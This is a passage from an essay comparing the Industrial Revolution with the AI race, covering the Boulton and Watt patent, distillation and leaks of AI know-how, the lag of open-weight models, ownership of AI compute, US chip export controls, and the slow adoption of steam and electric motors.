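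Watt's patent did not give Boulton and Watt control of steam power. They built about 500 engines before 1800, while other makers built several times as many, mostly Newcomen engines, which cost less and suited anyone with cheap coal. Some rivals made illegal copies, including John Wilkinson, the ironmaster who bored Watt's cylinders. The partners' pricing left most of the savings with their customers, and their income depended on judges enforcing a right that Parliament had granted, a protection that a company with a decisive strategic advantage would not need.

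Boulton and Watt are probably the closest industrial parallel to a single AI company with a large lead, but an AI company can hide its know-how more easily. Boulton and Watt had to put their engine in the customer's mine, where other engineers could inspect it, and publish a description of the invention to get the patent. An AI company can keep its model on its own computers, sell only the answers, and protect its methods by secrecy, which doesn't expire as a patent does.

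### How AI know-how spreads

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers whether AI companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying them. Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI.

Researchers still publish many of their methods. Even companies that hide their methods usually announce their results, so rivals learn what is possible and worth funding. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests with its model R1. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, R1 took about a tenth as much compute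 as o1.

People also carry know-how with them, as Slater did. AI researchers gossip, and some leave the largest companies for smaller rivals, as when OpenAI researchers moved to the French company Mistral. But Holker and other foreign recruiters could tempt British workmen with better pay, whereas today the leading companies generally pay the most. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders can therefore hire the best people from lagging companies, as well as read those companies' papers, so the spread of knowledge doesn't necessarily close the gap.

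Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, has no close industrial precedent. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. An AI model's answers carry a good deal of its ability, whereas a foreign spinner could not learn to build Arkwright's machine by examining the yarn. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has made the same accusation against Moonshot.

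Distillation can work with surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill R1, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies perform worse, though. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but less well on other tasks. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation could let a follower use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

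Espionage is harder to assess because successful spying usually stays secret. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. A thief who stole a finished model would get more than an industrial spy who stole a machine, because the model is a file that does the skilled work itself. The thief would not need to recruit a skilled worker like Slater to run it, but would still lack the methods for building the next model.

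A company can also give its model away by releasing the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Whether this continues depends on a few executives and governments. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favour of open release in 2024, but his company has since moved towards closed models. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1 openly, and Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

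### How far behind the open models are

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough upper limit on how long it takes a frontier ability to reach anyone with enough computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model must instead have a higher estimated score, the 2026 lag rises to six months.

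Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

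Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skill at hacking and related tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The newest figure, from October 2026, is also for cyber tasks and appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

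| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index of many tests | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 |
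| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI, which used some questions the developer could not have seen, put it eight months behind. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. It grew across the 17 benchmarks, but AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks, which was 6–10 months for most of 2025, had since fallen. AISI cautions against generalizing from this result to other abilities.

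Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how easy it is to overestimate the followers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described as rivalling the best American models on key benchmarks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then tested its cyber skills and found them well below the frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

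Each of these lags is the age of a closed model that open models have now caught up with. Nobody can yet measure how long today's best models will stay ahead. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it does not claim that open models will match them after a similar lag.

Still, copying clearly works in AI at present. A lag of four to ten months is about 20 to 60 times shorter than the nineteen years between Arkwright's mill and Slater's. That roughly matches Christiano's slogan of an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster, so followers have so far sped up along with the field. If progress accelerates much further, even a lag of a few months could leave them far behind.

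### Whether a laboratory can keep its secrets

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted that Britain failed to hoard its inventions but denied that an AI company would fail in the same way. Britain had to keep secrets across an entire economy, in which thousands of mechanics and mill hands knew something useful, while an AI company has far fewer people to watch. He also argued that leaks and spying would continue at roughly their present human pace even if research became much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own.

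He thought investors or a government could support such a project for several years, so it would not have to reveal its technology by selling it. Christiano objected that companies need chips, energy, data and other firms' private inventions, and that a project that traded for these would grow much faster than one that kept everything in-house. Another reader suggested a compromise in which the company sells the use of its AI without handing over the technology, as Google does with its search engine. Leading AI companies mostly do this now. Because of distillation, this protects their technology less completely than it protected Google's, but they can still hide more than Boulton and Watt could.

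In 2025 Kokotajlo went further, arguing that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research. If no human understood the important discoveries, no employee could sell them or take them to a rival, and a foreign government could not place a human spy among the researchers. He expected the developer to have little trouble preventing its AIs from leaking, and he thought rivals would find it much harder to hack a company whose AI was more advanced than theirs.

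Replacing human researchers with AIs would seriously weaken the analogy, because it would remove the channel that did most to spread British technology, skilled workers leaving with what they knew. But this would keep know-how inside the company only if the AIs were loyal and well guarded and their human managers knew very little about their work. Such managers would struggle to check whether the AIs were still working for them, so a careful company might choose to keep more people informed. Replacing people with software also makes a successful theft worse. Slater took one man's knowledge of cotton spinning to Rhode Island, but someone who stole the model would have the company's whole research staff and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

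The other participant in the 2025 exchange replied that espionage is probably only a small part of how technology spreads. Companies also give away clues when they sell products and demonstrate results. If AI makes it a hundred times faster to design something from scratch, it ought to speed up designing from clues at least as much. He also expected the leader to sell abroad, because foreign workers and factories would make its AI far more profitable.

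Kokotajlo agreed about the selling, and agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if every country had equally capable AI. But he was thinking of a leader whose AI is months ahead during very fast progress. Followers would reverse-engineer the leader's products at human speed, or with much weaker AI, and by the time they had a working copy the original would be out of date.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how good the followers' own AI would be. On present evidence, the followers would have models less than a year old, which are probably a great help in reverse engineering while progress continues at roughly its present rate. The leader could make this harder by keeping its best model for internal use or selling it only to customers it trusts. It would then lose sales, as Britain's machine makers did under the export ban, but a company that expected to dominate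 the world economy might accept the loss. A government might even block the spread of the technology to outgrow its rivals.

Know-how is also of limited use without the means to apply it. Ho points out that a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, while the rival kept improving. He doubts that all forms of copying combined can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Moses Brown already had a river and the money for a mill, so he mainly needed someone like Slater, whereas an AI company that hires someone with a rival's know-how still has to get the chips.

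## Who controlled the inputs, from coal to AI chips

Early factories needed coal, iron, raw cotton and customers. If one state had been able to withhold any of these from all other states, it might have dominated them even without keeping its inventions secret. Advanced AI requires chips that only a few companies can make.

No state could control the supply of coal. Britain mined more than any other country until about 1900, but Belgium, France, Germany and the United States also had large coalfields, so countries without coal could choose between sellers. In 1904 Russia sent its Baltic fleet halfway round the world to fight Japan. Britain, Japan's ally, refused to let the warships take on coal at its ports, so a German shipping line supplied them.

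Raw cotton came closer to a monopoly. In 1860 the southern United States grew more than three quarters of the cotton used in British mills. When the southern states broke away in 1861, many of their leaders believed that Britain would have to recognize the new country to get cotton, and planters held back their crop. The Union navy then blockaded the southern ports. Hundreds of thousands of Lancashire mill workers lost work, but Britain stayed neutral, and India, Egypt and Brazil exported more cotton.

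### How much Britain depended on trade

British income per person rose by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008), in *Made in America?*, estimate that it would have risen by only 5 percent if Britain had been almost completely closed to trade.

Clark and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The model divides the world into Britain, North America (with the Caribbean) and everywhere else. Each region has land, labour and capital, which can move between industries but not between regions. The model has eight industries, including cotton textiles, coal, and tropical raw materials such as raw cotton. They fitted it to trade and production figures for the 1760s and again for the 1850s.

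They also had to choose elasticities, which set how readily buyers switch between suppliers. They chose 5 for raw cotton and similar goods, so if American cotton becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to Indian cotton, British mills buy about 5 percent less of it relative to Indian cotton. To simulate a closed trade route, they cut a region's land, labour and capital to a twentieth of their true amounts and solved the equations again.

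| Trading partner removed | Loss to British consumers, 1760s | Loss to British consumers, 1850s | Fall in British cotton textile output, 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | under 2% | 1.6–3.6% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 1.7% | over 10% | over a third |
| Both | under 4% | over 27% | almost three fifths |

A 45 percent gain followed by a loss of just over 27 percent leaves a net gain of only about 6 percent (1.45 × 0.73 ≈ 1.06). Britain had much more to lose by the 1850s because its cotton industry exported about 60 percent of its output and its population had outgrown its farmland. Losing trade with North America alone would have done little harm, since other countries could supply cotton and buy cloth. British landowners would have gained from isolation, because scarcer food would have raised rents.

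The 5 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Clark and colleagues assume that in the 1760s people in the rest of the world were as rich on average as the English, which is hard to reconcile with Crafts's view that Britain was already more than twice as rich per head as China. The model compares two decades without following the years between them, so it leaves out any inventions that a shortage might have prompted. Clark and colleagues think the model may instead understate the loss from closing trade, because a smaller cotton industry would have had less reason to invent. Their estimate is also far above that of the economic historian Knick Harley, who put the cost of self-sufficiency in 1860 at about 6 percent of national income. Their productivity figures don't quite agree either. In the introduction, closing trade cuts productivity growth from 0.4 to 0.22 percent a year, but in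 the results it cuts growth by 0.11 percentage points, which would leave 0.29 percent. The safer conclusion is that Britain depended heavily on trade by the 1850s.

It is also unclear who could have closed the trade routes. Clark and colleagues imagine a victorious France doing so, and Napoleon did try, banning British goods from the parts of Europe he controlled from 1806. Smugglers brought them in through Heligoland, a small island off the German coast, and British merchants found new buyers in Latin America. By 1810 Napoleon's own government was licensing some trade with Britain and collecting duties on it, and at the end of that year Russia reopened its ports to neutral ships carrying British goods. Britain had the stronger navy throughout, and Clark and colleagues stress that its access to world markets depended on military power as well as cheap cloth.

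In *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson took the trade result to mean that the unit that industrialized was Western Europe. Britain, which started the process, gained little compared with its neighbours, while Western Europe gained a good deal compared with outsiders. The colonial record fits this reading well, but the model can't confirm it, because it has no separate region for Western Europe and groups France with India and China. By the 1850s India was one of the main customers for British cotton cloth, so Britain relied partly on trade with people it ruled. For AI, Hanson's reading suggests that a leader who needs foreign suppliers and customers will share some of its gains with them, though perhaps on very unequal terms.

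### Electricity in the United States

Electricity is a harder case for the view that industrial power stays dispersed, because in the United States a few companies came to own most of the industry. Two manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, dominated the market for heavy equipment. By 1896 they had about 300 patent lawsuits pending, many against each other, and they settled by agreeing to share their patents. Smaller manufacturers then faced two large companies that were no longer fighting each other over patents. The agreement ran until 1911 and gave General Electric 62.5 percent of the business under the shared patents and Westinghouse 37.5 percent.

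The companies that generated and sold electricity merged too. Samuel Insull, who had been Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago power company in 1892. He built larger generators, cut prices and bought neighbouring power companies. He expanded beyond Chicago through holding companies, which mainly own shares in other companies.

Holding companies let a small investment control a very large business. Suppose a power company raises half its money from bonds and non-voting shares and the other half from voting shares. Whoever holds half the voting shares controls the company after paying for a quarter of it. If a holding company buys that quarter and raises its own money in the same way, its controller needs only a quarter of a quarter. With n levels, the controller must supply a fraction

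(1/4)ⁿ

of the money in the power company. With three levels, one million dollars controls 64 million. Some American utilities had more levels than this, and when the other shares were widely scattered, much less than half the votes could be enough.

By 1932, thirteen groups controlled about three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, and the three largest held more than 40 percent. Insull's group supplied roughly a tenth of the country's power, across 32 states. State regulators could do little about companies this large. In 1927 the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not set the price of electricity sold across its border.

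The power companies spent heavily on publicity and lobbying, but they never came close to governing the country. They also relied heavily on debt, and Insull's main holding company failed in 1932 after share prices collapsed. He fled to Greece, and after his return juries acquitted him of fraud and embezzlement. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act despite fierce opposition from the companies, which sent members of Congress thousands of telegrams under other people's names. The Act generally limited each holding company to one connected system and told the Securities and Exchange Commission to break up the rest. The companies fought it in court, but the Supreme Court upheld the break-up powers in 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

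Concentrated private ownership of a general-purpose technology therefore did not give its owners control of the state. But the break-up took more than twenty years from when the Act passed. It was also a fairly easy case for a government, because power stations can't move abroad and their owners had no weapons.

### Who has the computing power

American companies own most of the compute for AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found about 75 percent of the systems' computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies' share of computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

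More recent figures measure ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that their share was 63 percent at the start of 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. These figures don't show that China's share fell from 15 to 5 percent in a year, because Pilz and colleagues counted computers by location, in a sample that covered only 10–20 percent of world capacity, while Epoch AI counted chips by owner and left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

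The company that owns a chip is also not always the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, and Google rents out many of its own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

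| Company | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 5 owned; its AI laboratory probably used less than half |
| Meta | 2.3 owned; perhaps half for its most advanced AI |
| OpenAI | 1.7, nearly all rented |
| Anthropic | 1 or more, nearly all rented |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 owned |

The rows overlap because Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google. OpenAI used about 10–15 percent of the compute then in operation, and the five American developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems for advertisements and videos, and many other uses.

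The companies' dependence on each other is unusual for such close rivals. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose models compete with its own, and in 2026 it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that thought it was about to win could, in principle, end the lease. Losing a large customer and probably facing a lawsuit wouldn't matter much to a company that expected to dominate the world.

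The two leading developers may soon hold a larger share. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and both keep quadrupling while the world total keeps tripling, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ,

which reaches about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The companies would have to outbid almost everyone else for chips, and once they had most of the supply they could grow only as fast as manufacturers could.

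The cost of AI computing excludes most competitors. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion and drew as much power as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues estimate that, if past trends continue, the largest system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint, and think companies may get round it by spreading a single training run over several sites. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, and world spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of world output. A cotton mill of the 1780s, by contrast, cost a few thousand pounds, which a handful of local merchants could raise.

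Christiano's argument from incentives holds only if several parties can afford such sums. Perhaps half a dozen in the United States and a few in China now can, so the argument still holds, but by a much smaller margin than in an industry where thousands of people could start a factory.

### The suppliers behind the chips

Several steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one supplier, or very few. Nvidia designs most of the chips but has no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, along with the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that project extreme ultraviolet light onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source from its own subsidiary in California. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the high-bandwidth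 memory that the chips need. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

Nineteenth-century industry had no supplier like ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If a British machine maker refused an order, the customer could go to John Cockerill in Belgium. But ASML's monopoly only lets it refuse customers or charge them a great deal. It could not make an AI chip by itself, and neither could TSMC or Nvidia. Their governments are in much the same position, because no country has every step of production within its borders.

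The United States has the strongest hold on the AI chip supply chain. It is home to Nvidia and most of the largest customers, and it claims the right to require licenses for goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment. These allied governments could reverse their decisions.

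### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The government tightened the rules a year later because Nvidia had designed new chips that fell just below the limits, according to Reuters in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirements worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the extension.

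Chinese companies took advantage of the gap by renting chips abroad. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy restricted chips wherever it was located, as BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, reminded exporters in May 2026. But a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore could buy the chips freely and rent them to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that renting supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22 percent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If those proportions also applied at the end of 2025, China's share of world compute was closer to 10 percent than to 5.

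The American government also relaxed the controls deliberately. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, then its second-best chip, in return for a 25 percent fee. Reuters reported in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) that officials described this as a compromise because they thought a complete ban would help the Chinese chip designer Huawei. From December 2025 to May 2026 American officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in raw calculation, so if all of these were H200s and all arrived, they would almost double the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The true increase is probably smaller, since some of the chips were weaker and the Chinese government had told companies not to use American technology.

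In November 2026 the United States closed much of the rental gap. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, which is less than half a percent of the number in Colossus. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need one to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but this exemption may be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance both run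 such systems and build advanced AI models.

Chip smuggling remains a problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of it, but at a Senate hearing in December 2026 he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Mint reports one case in which an American official visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers. According to prosecutors, the official saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real servers, and the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The United States had only eight such officials worldwide in 2025, though it planned to have 20 by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says on the basis of his own research that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies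 developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

Nvidia has since promised to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that checks each chip's identity and location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). In early December 2026, Congress was still considering bills that would further tighten export controls.

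These controls have leaked, much as the British bans on exporting machinery did, and for similar reasons. Suppliers want to sell, middlemen can make a lot of money, and officials disagree about whether a ban keeps foreigners behind or leads them to learn to do without the imports. But foreigners could copy a smuggled spinning machine a hundred times, whereas copying an AI chip takes a factory like TSMC's, so each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Epoch AI therefore doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American total, so the controls can keep a large gap open even if they leak.

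### Coal and chips compared

A state that controlled the supply of AI chips would have more power over its rivals than any coal exporter had. Chips come from far fewer places, and their buyers have no good substitute. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, so a government can roughly estimate how much computing power others have. This also helps rivals of the leader in AI, who can see it pulling ahead even if it keeps its best AI secret.

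A cut-off also takes effect more slowly for chips than for coal. Burning coal uses it up, so a country that loses its supply suffers within weeks. Chips last for years, and a country that can't buy new ones keeps the ones it has, though if the world total triples every year, its share falls to a third of its former level after one year and to a ninth after two. Control of the supply could therefore be decisive in a transition that takes several years. If the transition takes only several months, the chips already installed matter more, and the supply chain is a weaker check on the leader than people often suppose. If the Netherlands and Taiwan stopped all deliveries tomorrow, American companies would still own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute.

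No single company is in such a strong position. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the total, and four other American companies have large holdings. The US government could also act against any of them faster than it did against the power companies. In December 1917, it took over the country's privately owned railways two days after President Wilson announced that it would. To resist a takeover, a company would have to become powerful enough before officials understood what it had, while relying on data centres that soldiers could occupy or disconnect.

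But because the American government could take over these companies, it is also the most plausible decisive actor. At the height of its industrial lead, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and had no way to stop France or Germany from making their own. The American government could take control of nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute and has at least partial control over who gets more. Nobody has authority over it as Congress had over the power companies, although courts, elections and Congress itself might restrain a president who tried to use this advantage to dominate the world.

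Foreign governments can also resist. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment and many weapons. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 and suspended its broadest restrictions only after reaching a trade deal with the United States. It is also developing its own chips, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Huawei's manufacturers lack ASML's best machines, so they are unlikely to match TSMC soon. But TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles, and China might destroy them if its government expected to lose everything.

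## How slow adoption spread the gains

A state with plenty of coal, or a company with plenty of chips, gains little from a general-purpose technology until people work out how to use it. With steam and electricity this took decades, because users had to replace buildings and machines that still worked, learn new skills and reorganize their businesses. Defenders of the industrial analogy say this delay helped keep power dispersed, and some expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace.

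### Steam power

Steam took until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, to supply as much power as water in Britain. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) gives the standard estimates.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
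| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Early engines used too much coal. Watt's burned about 12.5 pounds an hour for each horsepower. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they needed better boilers and did not pay in textile mills until the 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

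Crafts calculated how much steam added each year to the growth of output per worker. For engines in mines and factories, the sum is

contribution = s × k + c,

where s is the engine owners' share of national income, k is the growth rate of steam power per worker, and c is the yearly saving from cheaper steam as a share of national output. From 1800 to 1830, s was 0.4 percent and k was 3.9 percent a year, so the first term comes to less than 0.02 percentage points, and c was close to zero. Steam power was growing quickly, but it was too small a part of the economy to matter much. From 1850 to 1870, s was 1.2 percent, k was 5.2 percent and c was 0.06 points, which makes 0.12 points in total. Crafts then added railways and steamships.

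| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Steam had its greatest effect on growth 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and more than half of that effect came from railways. These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and towns that steady steam power made possible, but Crafts thinks those also came mostly after 1850. Other inventions mattered more in the early decades. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to new technology, but only a small part of it to steam.

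### From one shaft to many motors

A typical American factory of 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and when the engine broke down the whole factory stopped.

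Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines a short shaft with its own motor, so that managers could switch off a department that had no work. This arrangement typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total costs.

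The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine and removing the shafts altogether. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, run overhead cranes where the belts had been, and add a department without stopping the others. Engineers of the time often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

The change was still slow. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Separate motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending shared shafts for many uses, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its long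 shafts until 1962.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow start mainly to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around electric motors. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

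Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a general cause, but electricity was probably not the only one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, and employers had more reason to choose and train workers carefully. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other.

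Paul David had already used this history to explain why the spread of computers by the 1980s did not seem to have raised measured productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far from Edison's lamp and first power stations as people in 1990 were from the first microprocessors. In 1900 only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and electric motors would take another two decades to supply half of factory power, so computers might also raise productivity later.

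According to figures that Crafts uses, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. The wait for productivity gains was shorter with each technology, at about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for the microprocessor. Three cases can't establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that AI must take 40 years.

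### Why the delay left nobody in control

When a technology pays off through reorganization, its users discover much of how to use it well. Edison's company could sell motors to a printing works, but the printers had to work out where to put the presses. Thousands of manufacturers did this for themselves and shared the gains with their workers and customers. The electrical companies controlled important patents and most of the power supply, but they could not take back what the manufacturers had learnt. Some users also publicized their methods. Henry Ford, for example, was deliberately open about his assembly lines, and other companies quickly copied them in the 1920s.

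The delay also gave rivals and governments time to respond. A foreign government that noticed Britain's lead in steam in 1830 had at least twenty years before steam made its largest contribution to British growth. That country's manufacturers could start with the latest engines, while many British firms still had old ones that worked well enough to keep. Parliament passed its first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, when steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. A transition that delivered its gains in a single year would not have given Parliament time to act so early.

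In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding summarizes his theory of great-power competition, which is based on the same history. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries matters much more to a country's rise than inventing it first. His main example is machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science and built very sophisticated tools, but the United States used machine tools in more industries and overtook them.

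Ding credits American engineering schools and the links between industries. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states land to fund colleges that taught practical subjects. Ding says the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory that had little connection with industry.

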